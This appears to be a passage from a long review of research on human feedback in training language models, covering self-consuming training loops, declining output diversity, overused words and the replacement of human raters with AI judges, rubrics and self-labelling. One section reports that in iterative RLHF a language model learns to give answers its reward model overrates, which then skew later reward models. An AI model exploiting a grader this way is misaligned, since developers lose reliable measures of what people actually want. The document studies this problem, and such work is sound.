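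This model treats reactions to different outputs as independent, so it has no lasting groups of people with shared tastes. It describes differences of mood or attention better than political or cultural divisions. What survives repeated selection depends heavily on which of the two models of disagreement fits real raters.

The people who train a model may also want something different from the people who use it. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which a model's owner picks outputs for training and the public then picks which of the new model's outputs to share. They analyse three cases:

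- If the owner and the public have the same favourites, the model converges on those favourites and variety disappears quickly.
- If some of their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive. Work that one side loves and the other merely likes disappears.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public only influences which of them become most common.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can simultaneously keep both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point.

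Who selects, and when, can matter as much as what each side wants. The owner's power in the last case depends on each new model being trained directly on the owner's picks. If both sides' picks instead shaped the model in every round, and K were very large, their rewards would add up. For example, if the owner rated three outputs 3, 2 and 0 and the public rated them 0, 2 and 3, the second output would win with a total of 4, even though it was neither side's favourite.

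Real data is only a partial defence against malicious selection. Wei and Zhang show that the guarantee that the model will do better than the real data can fail when malicious users' rewards oppose everyone else's. Real data keeps the model near its starting point, but the developer can't use it to identify which selections were honest.

### When preferences change along with the model

People's tastes may also change as they see more AI output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift users' opinions and that people produce more similar work with AI. In their model, people pick outputs that suit their current tastes, the next generative model trains on those outputs, and people's tastes then move a little towards what it produces.

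If the loop uses no other data, any output can become the final winner, provided that the model and the public both start with a strong enough bias towards it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". People see a slightly more common output more often, come to like it more, and then pick it more often. The public ends up fully satisfied with a model that produces only one output. That satisfaction would be poor evidence that the outcome was good, because a different start could have produced a different favourite.

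If every round includes enough fixed data, the loop ends in the same place wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, again with a program in place of people. When the simulated public initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10 per cent of images to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When it initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90 per cent real data in each round, all ten classes stayed roughly equal in both cases.

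These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of changing preferences. The simulated tastes moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output each round, and Ferbach and colleagues had already found the same result with a fixed preference for planes. For choices as decisive as those in the experiment, the proof guarantees a single end point only if picks make up less than one ten-billionth of the data, far below the 10 per cent at which the experiment was stable.

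Developers can choose the fixed data to replace what selection removes. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 per cent of the images, although the simulated public began with a preference for planes. When an even mix of real images supplied half the data, these classes were all below the target, at 6 to 8 per cent. A mix designed to contain more of these classes met the target when it supplied only a third of the data. The even mix had to supply 80 per cent to meet the target, and the designed mix cost about a third less than that.

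In repeated RLHF, developers also retrain the reward model on the language model's latest answers, which normally corrects the reward model's mistakes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can instead reinforce them. The language model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers then fill the training data for the next reward model. In their small experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

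They trace the problem to the usual practice of training the language model as if the reward model were fixed, although the language model's current answers will shape the next reward model. They add a penalty based on how an answer would change the reward model at the next retraining. This prevented the problem in simulations and in a test with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Fresh feedback is therefore not always enough to prevent the problem, because the model being trained also determines which answers are judged.

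### When models train on one another's output

Text from one company's chatbot can end up in another company's training data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own output and each other's. Some of the output is picked by each model's users, and the rest is unselected. With enough real data, the two models settle into a stable state. The researchers then ask whether adding more human picks brings a model closer to what its users want.

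More selection helps a single model by this measure, but it can harm two models that learn from each other, even if selection pushes them in the right direction. Suppose each round of selection raises a model's accuracy by one point but lowers its clarity by one point. The gain in accuracy does not build up, but the loss of clarity does, because the other model copies the unclear style and passes 80 per cent of it back. The loss grows to 5 points (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …). If each lost point of clarity also lowers accuracy by half a point, the model ends up 1.5 points less accurate than it would have been without the selection.

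Zhang and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulation simple enough to check against their formulas. Extra picks for one model pushed in a direction that should also have helped the other. The second model improved when the two models influenced each other weakly, but got worse when the influence was strong.

They also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and the other with users who preferred cool ones. The researchers then raised the share of picks in the first model's data from 50 to 60 per cent. This moved its images closer to its users' taste when no more than 30 per cent of its generated data came from the other model. In a setting where more came from the other model, the extra picks moved the first model's images further from that taste, partly because many of the picks then came from the model that favoured cool colours.

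Their experiment with language models did not show the same reversal. They trained one small model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, then had each learn entirely from data suited to the other's task. The first got better at summarising short texts and the second at paraphrasing long articles, but each model's performance on its original kind of text hardly changed. Picks from another product's users may therefore do nothing for the task a developer cares about, even when they do no harm.

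*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* extends the analysis to any number of models. It leaves out human selection, so it shows the problems that selection would have to counteract. Errors can pass from model to model and return to the one where they began. If each model in such a loop enlarges the errors on average, that loop alone can make the whole network unstable.

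Sharing output also makes models more alike. Suppose four models have different real data, and each draws its synthetic data equally from all four. If half of every model's training data is synthetic and the models learn it perfectly, the variance between their average outputs is a quarter of the variance between the averages of their real data. If 80 per cent is synthetic, it is a twenty-fifth. In experiments with four image generators trained on different classes of CIFAR-10, denser links between the models and more synthetic data generally reduced their differences.

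A company's raters can restore differences that have disappeared in this way only if the model still produces something distinctive for them to pick. Raters could also make models more alike if those at every company have similar tastes, because each model would then move towards the same favourites.

### How much of this applies to large language models?

No experiment here had people choose a large language model's outputs over many generations. The language models had at most about a billion parameters, and the experiments that selected outputs usually did so with an automatic measure. The theory is therefore a better guide to what can happen, and in which direction, than to how fast it will happen to a real assistant.

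Real training also runs for fewer rounds than the theorems cover. Meta trained five RLHF versions of Llama 2. But a single RLHF stage can apply as much selection as many rounds of picking. By the formula β = 1/t, the ideal solution at Llama 2's β of 0.01 is equivalent to 100 rounds of selection with the same rewards. Meta stopped training early, which kept the real figure well below 100.

The proofs usually assume that each new model learns its training data perfectly. A real model is limited by its size and by the number of examples, and training it on one kind of answer also changes its answers to other prompts. These imperfections could preserve some variety by accident, or they could add the random losses of variety that cause model collapse when there is no selection. Proofs that assume perfect learning can't show which effect is larger.

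Developers also rarely train a new model only on the previous model's selected output. They usually start from a large corpus that still contains a lot of human text, which acts much like the fixed data in the proofs. The protection depends on how much that text influences the final model, and its share of the corpus is an imperfect guide to this. If a long preference stage follows pretraining, the model can move far from human text even if people wrote most of the text it learned from.

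Finally, most of these loops have one pool of outputs, while an assistant responds to millions of different prompts. If it converged completely, it would have one answer to each prompt, or a few that raters liked equally. That would be an improvement for "What is 7 × 8?", but everyone who asked for a poem about the sea would get much the same poem. Raters might never notice, because they judge only a few answers at a time.

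## Does human feedback keep model writing like human writing?

Post-trained models write less like people than base models do, and their answers to the same prompt are more alike. Human feedback causes part of this, but imitation training also contributes, sometimes more. It is harder to tell how far model text has moved from human writing, because few researchers have measured how much people's answers to the same prompt vary.

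### Distance from human text

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared model writing with human writing. They took the openings of scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles that people had written, and had base models and their post-trained versions continue each one. They kept continuations about as long as the human original.

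They first measured overlap with a large collection of text from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the collection, then averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of writing, the human originals overlapped most, followed by the base models' continuations and then the post-trained models'. The differences were smallest for opinion pieces.

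Pangram, the most accurate of the AI detectors tested, flagged 98.5 per cent of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2 per cent of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5 and 2.9 per cent.

Neither measure fully tests whether text reads as human. A base model that copies a passage from the web does well on overlap, and detectors may be better at recognising the style of assistants than machine writing in general. Anand and colleagues also screened out garbled continuations by the base models, so these figures show base models at their best. Still, both measures show a difference in the same direction, and since each pair of models shares its pretraining, that difference must come from post-training, though the comparison can't show which stage is responsible.

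*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour. Base models matched people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. Across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the base models got better at matching people's responses, while the gap between them and their post-trained versions grew.

### Overused words

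Readers notice this change most easily in vocabulary. When Juzek and Ward had Llama continue biomedical abstracts, the verb "underscore" rose from 4 uses per million words in the base model's output to 125 in the post-trained model's, and "firstly" rose from 2 to 119. Of the 32 words that other researchers had already identified as typical of AI text, 28 were more common in the post-trained model's output than in the base model's.

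Juzek and Ward found that raters slightly preferred such words, but the preference is probably weaker in an ordinary comparison. They generated 500 versions of each abstract and paired the ones with the most and fewest of these words, so the contrast was much sharper than a rater would usually see.

The experiment also didn't test "delve", the most notorious of these words. Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained it or any of 20 other well-known "AI words", because many people now recognise and dislike them. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), suggested that raters treat "delve" differently from other overused words. Participants may also have recognised and disliked "nuanced". They chose the wordier version 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5 per cent of the time when it didn't.

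It is unclear why raters would like the words that models overuse. They may skim unfamiliar text and treat formal words as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the models may have picked up a change in the language early and exaggerated it.

### How alike are a model's answers?

A model could use ordinary words and still be unlike people as a group if it wrote much the same thing every time. Researchers measure variety both among answers to one prompt (per-input diversity) and among answers to different prompts (across-input diversity). Across-input diversity is low if a model writes in the same style whatever the prompt.

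Answers can be similar in wording or in meaning. To measure wording, researchers count the different words and short phrases in the answers. To measure meaning, they convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what it says, and calculate the cosine similarity between pairs. The similarity is 1 for answers with the same embedding and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used both measures in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* to separate the effect of human preferences from that of imitation. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, then applied RLHF using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both the imitation model and the RLHF model.

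The RLHF model's summaries of any one post were far more alike than the imitation model's, in both wording and meaning. Across different posts, the loss of diversity was much smaller. A third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues found no clear loss of diversity on general instructions either, though they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

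The RLHF model also wrote better summaries. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred them to the imitation model's, including on news articles, which neither model had trained on.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same comparison for four newer models. Summaries of the same post had an average similarity of 0.54 to 0.56 after imitation training, depending on the model, and 0.67 to 0.76 after RLHF. These two studies are the clearest evidence that training on people's preferences reduces variety, because they measured the same models before and after that training.

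### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models converge on similar answers, so people who use different models may see little variety. They took 100 open-ended prompts based on real users' requests and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82.

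Some answers matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When all 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers appeared to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute how much can be concluded from the similarity scores. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be far more similar than that, because they share a subject and usually a format.

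Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. Pairs of these answers already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 or 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

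Schaeffer and colleagues also tried 12 subjects and found that answers about time were among the least varied. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, 90 per cent mentioned a river and 3 per cent mentioned weaving. The other comparisons were many but individually rare, and there was no second large group.

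The most serious gap is that nobody asked people to write these metaphors. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and they might choose that metaphor very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them. These studies therefore show that models' writing is alike, but not how much more alike it is than people's.

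### Why the variety falls

One proposed cause is that raters like familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference among raters "typicality bias". They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness.

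They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and calculated how probable each answer was according to a base model. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the result held with two different base models. To see what this does in training, suppose the reward for an answer is

true quality + α × log(reference probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. In the ideal RLHF solution, the new probability is then proportional to

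reference probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 50 per cent of its answers, a thief in 30 per cent and a weaver in 20 per cent, and all three metaphors are equally good. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the formula cubes each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The river rises to 78 per cent, the thief falls to 17 per cent and the weaver falls to 5 per cent.

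A preference for typical text can make a model's output as a whole less like human writing. Each answer from the new model is more ordinary than before, but if the original mix of answers matched what people write, the new mix matches it less closely.

The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence that it causes most of the loss. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The researchers also estimated α from the average probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used in it directly. Typicality bias also doesn't explain the overused words. Llama's base model hardly ever wrote "nuanced", so a preference for text that is probable under the base model should have made the word rarer.

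The training objective can also reduce variety even when raters are unbiased. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer rhyming poems, 40 per cent prefer free verse, and both groups judge carefully. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, rhyming poems earn 0.41 points more reward. If the reference model writes both equally often, training with β = 1 gives 60 per cent rhyming poems, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1 it gives 98 per cent. The objective is designed to produce a high average reward, not answers in proportion to people's tastes. Repeated selection eliminates variety through the same arithmetic.

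Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that the optimisation itself affects variety. When they used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation model, instead of training on it, the chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as the imitation model's own. In their experiments, a stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and variety among summaries of the same post. The penalty ought to preserve variety, and they could not explain why it didn't.

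The third cause comes before any preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked variety of meaning through the development of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
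|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | | | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during imitation. Its example answers came from two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this is why its own answers became so uniform. Instruct started from the Think model after imitation and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. This restored some variety, but preference training removed it again.

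Imitation can make a model's writing more varied or less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the text they should resemble, and that training on that text can correct either too much or too little variety. A model that imitates two chatbots will move towards their level of variety.

The Olmo figures are weaker evidence about human feedback because GPT models judged some of Instruct's preference pairs and the reinforcement learning used automatic checks. But the figures show that a developer could use no human raters in post-training and still get a narrow model.

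### When less variety is an improvement

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the Olmo base model got 56 per cent of its answers right and Think got 93 per cent, so Think's answers had to become more alike. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on a set of programming problems. Most of the apparent narrowing on the programming problems therefore came from producing fewer faulty programs.

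The trade-off between quality and variety is harder to judge for stories, which have no correct answer. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, but sixteen from either post-trained model, Think or Instruct, contained about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time. A post-trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one good story, but a teacher who asks it for thirty, or thirty pupils who each ask for one, would soon notice the repetition.

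Think's stories used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's (scoring 0.80 against 0.23) but varied less in meaning (0.20 against 0.54). A test that only counted words would have missed the drop in variety of meaning.

### Getting variety back

Developers can reward variety during training. Sun and colleagues did this by adding a curiosity bonus to RLHF. A small network predicts how the language model's internal state will change with the next token. The model gets a bonus when that prediction is poor, but only if it chose a token other than its most likely one. The bonus shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the effect of a given choice.

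The table shows their results for summaries of Reddit posts. Lower similarity means more variety. Each model's pair of reward figures comes from its own reward model, so rewards can't be compared between rows.

| Model | Similarity after imitation | After RLHF | After RLHF with curiosity | Reward, RLHF | Reward, with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
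| Gemma 7B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The bonus did not lower the reward here, and lowered it by at most 0.03 points on a second task, general instructions. But it recovered only 6 to 18 per cent of the variety of meaning that RLHF had removed, compared with 8 to 51 per cent of the lost variety in phrases. The same reward model guided the training and graded the results, so the table would not show a fall in quality that the reward model can't detect.

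Other methods change which answers the model learns from. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that is designed to keep good but rare answers when choosing training data, and another that explicitly rewards novelty and surprise.

Users can get some variety back without any training. Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee and got the same joke each time. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers at once, along with the probability of each. This helps because a request for one joke has a single most likely answer, while the most likely list of five jokes contains different ones. People rated how different the results were on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

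| | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as ordinary prompting, on an automatic measure, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, while asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. The basic version somewhat lowered writing quality, especially in smaller models, but asking larger models to reason first avoided this.

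Asking for probabilities may not help with other kinds of question. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many valid answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possible answers with a plain request for all of them and 78 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

Rewording a request can also reduce repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most models would say and avoid it. The most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent of the answers they could classify to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

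These results are evidence against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that prompting alone can't solve the problem. They had only tried switching off Think's reasoning, which made its answers worse but no more varied. Much of the base model's variety evidently survives post-training, even if ordinary requests rarely bring it out.

More variety doesn't necessarily make text more human. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being urged to donate to charity, and compared the results with real conversations. With verbalized sampling, the distribution of simulated donations was closer to the real one, and some of the simulated people resisted or changed their minds. But their language was still more complex than that of the real participants.

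Prompting restored some of the range of human behaviour, but not the way people write. Measurements so far suggest that human feedback usually moves a model's writing further from human writing.

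## How much of the feedback still comes from people, and does it matter?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows what share of their feedback comes from people. Some developers who publish their methods use no human comparisons, and others use a modest number to train a model that does most of the judging. Much of the paid human work has moved to writing questions, ideal answers and marking criteria. Whether this matters depends on the task. A model can often judge truthfulness or helpfulness about as well as a hired rater, because it has learned those ideas from human text, but it can't guess a preference that nobody has stated.

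### What developers disclose

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. A comparison by a leading model costs less than a cent. A small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000, which buys 50,000 at $10 each. The same money would buy 50 million model comparisons at a cent each. The gap is growing because human labour costs about the same each year while models get better and cheaper.

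According to the textbook, the balance between human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with its collection methods. Companies see this data as a competitive advantage, so the biggest buyers have a reason to disclose little about it. Published recipes may therefore understate how much human feedback the leading models receive.

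*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose loss of variety Karouzos and colleagues tracked. Its reasoning version, Think, was trained on 200,000 preference pairs that nobody had compared. For each prompt, the developers took one answer from Qwen3 32B and another from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size, and always counted the larger model's answer as the better one. They chose this method because training Think to imitate more of the larger model's answers made it worse, but the contrast between good and bad answers was still useful.

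This stage raised the seven-billion-parameter Think model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent and its score on a coding benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1. Its score for following precise instructions fell by two points. People did supply some of the prompts, including about 40,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The Instruct version of Olmo 3 used a different mixture. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs made by the same rule, 125,000 that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 longer conversations, also machine-made.

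NVIDIA uses more human judgement. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs of answers, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human judgements. To make more pairs, the developers had a strong model write bad answers, for instance by giving it a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and paired them with good answers from a weaker model. Otherwise the reward model could have learned just to recognise the stronger model's writing.

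*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combined HelpSteer3 with votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety examples, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused that mixture. Reusing comparisons costs little, but they become less relevant as models change, and HelpSteer3's raters never saw answers from these later models.

### How a model gives feedback

The best-known early method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model applies them. The textbook describes two stages, which work as follows:

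1. The model answers a prompt, then receives one of the principles, such as a question about whether the answer encourages violence. It criticises its answer and rewrites it.
2. It repeats this with other principles. Developers then train the model to imitate the final versions.
3. A feedback model receives a prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and one or more of the principles. It picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely.
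4. A reward model learns from many such picks, and reinforcement learning proceeds as it would with human comparisons.

Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. Answer A suggests letting down the neighbour's tyres, and Answer B suggests a formal complaint. If the principle is to avoid encouraging harm, the feedback model should pick B. No person has compared the answers, but people influenced the choice by writing the principle and the text from which the feedback model learned what counts as harm.

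Early feedback models chose between two answers without explanation, and developers checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next token. Newer ones usually write out their reasoning first. NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano. It writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then rates the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

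NVIDIA trained this judge by reinforcement learning to reproduce the scores in its preference data, most of which came from people. The judge's reward falls by one for each point its scores differ from those in the data, and by ten if it uses the wrong format. If raters scored two answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge predicts 3 and 2 with a ranking of 3, its reward is −2.

The trained judge then makes far more comparisons than the people did. In each training step, Nemotron 3 Nano writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and has the judge compare each with the next, which takes 16. That makes 2,048 comparisons per step, so after 20 steps the judge has made more comparisons than HelpSteer3 contains.

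The final reward also included a bonus for brevity, which no rater had asked for. NVIDIA added it because Nemotron 3 Nano's reasoning kept getting longer during this stage, although the judge saw only the final answers. The model's output then became about 30 per cent shorter without losing accuracy.

### Where the human work has gone

A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies now pay professionals to write tests for this kind of work, usually rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model can use to grade an answer.

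The textbook gives an example of a rubric for a prompt from a museum curator, who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. The rubric has ten criteria. Five are strict rules, such as that the response must list exactly five artefacts and that each must come from a different culture and period. The other five concern qualities such as clarity and engaging language. Many rubrics are machine-written, because a training set may need a separate one for every prompt.

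The trade in expert-written material is large. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (Lora Kelley, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, New York Times, 2026, reprinted in The Star). In January, Fortune (2026) had reported about $2 million a day and an average rate of $86 an hour. At that rate, $4 million would pay for about an hour and a half of work per contractor per day, which means many of them must work irregularly or part-time.

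Rates for specialists are often higher. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports recruiters offering $100 an hour or more in November, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 or more. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explained why he thinks AI companies need rubrics more than raw text in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, though his company profits from selling rubrics.

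The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Some write rubrics, check other people's rubrics, or use rubrics to mark chatbots' answers. Some write ideal answers, or explain their reasoning step by step in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others look for "stumpers", questions that current models get wrong. One worker found this surprisingly hard, since a model may pass an advanced physics exam but tell a passenger to change trains between two lines that never meet.

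In the most elaborate projects, a team of professionals pretends to work for an invented company. They produce a hundred or more emails, meeting notes and forecasts about, for example, a mining firm considering a move into data centres. A second team uses these files to set tasks that the model fails, then writes the rubrics and ideal answers.

Some people still grade answers directly. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science writer John Horgan quotes an email from Mercor offering work as a "generalist", which includes grading a model's output and writing prompts and reference answers. Users also do some grading for free when ChatGPT shows them two answers and asks which is better, but companies don't always train on those choices and may only use them to compare models. Cai and Li point out that companies also can't easily check whether users choose carefully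 by repeating a question or including one with a known answer, as they can with paid raters.

A rubric contains much more information than a comparison. The museum rubric is around 200 tokens, which is about 200 bits by the rule of thumb of one bit per token, while a comparison carries at most one bit. A rubric can also state facts, such as the correct result of a physics problem.

But in reinforcement learning, the rubric goes to the grader, and the model being trained receives only a score. If ten criteria are pass-or-fail and count equally, there are eleven possible scores, so the model gets at most about 3.5 bits of feedback per answer. An expert's ideal answer can reach the model more directly if developers train the model to imitate it.

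### Can a model's labels replace people's?

The textbook describes early experiments from 2023 onwards, including those of Lee and colleagues, in which AI feedback seemed able to replace human comparisons entirely, particularly on tests of chat. Later work used broader tests that included some reasoning, and found that a mixture of human and AI feedback did best. Miranda and colleagues (2024), for example, sent the difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model.

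Combining human and model labels can be much cheaper than using human labels alone. If people judge 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons at $10 each and a model judges the rest at a cent each, the total is about $101,000. Having people judge all of them would cost $1 million.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed both human labels and a separate judge. They had a base model label its own training examples, looking for the set of labels with the highest

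score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others. A contradiction is, for example, a pair of labels stating both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.

The claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests" can each be reversed. Labelling both claims and their reversals "true" would be predictable but contradictory. Labelling only the original two "true" removes the contradictions, and each of those labels makes the other easier to predict because both fit the same idea of harmlessness.

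The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or changes one label at a time, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on it sometimes accepts a worse score, which helps it recover from a poor start. When the search is finished, the model trains on the labels.

The table shows how accurate Llama 3.1 models were on new examples after training on different labels. The small model did the mathematics task, and the 70-billion-parameter model did the others.

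| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels for helpfulness came from human raters, and the other labels are the benchmarks' correct answers. Five people who tried the blog task were right only about 60 per cent of the time, so a model trained on their labels would have learned much less than it was capable of.

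The helpfulness result is the most relevant to RLHF. The human training labels came from one person per pair, while the test counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of four people. The model's own labels therefore helped it predict a group's judgement better than one person's labels did. This doesn't show that the model was better than people at identifying what was helpful, because people still defined the right answer.

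Wen and colleagues then tried the method on an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the base model label 5,000 pairs and trained a reward model on these labels. They trained a second reward model on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products, then ran reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes with each. On average, the two assistants did equally well. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code, perhaps because Anthropic's human labels are especially good on questions with clear answers. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the experiment doesn't show which one people would prefer.

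The method failed on one task, which Wen and colleagues had designed to defeat it. They imagined someone who prefers poems containing the word "sun", made pairs in which only one poem contained it, and had the model choose the better poem. It did no better than chance. The model had a general concept of a good poem, but no way to discover this particular preference.

Most real preferences fall somewhere between these cases. A base model's training data contains plenty about honesty and kindness, but is less likely to cover how a particular hospital wants its staff to word bad news. Making the model's own labels consistent with each other won't supply that information.

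### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have a lot of random error but little bias, and that the reverse is true of AI labels. If this is right, buying more labels improves human feedback but not AI feedback.

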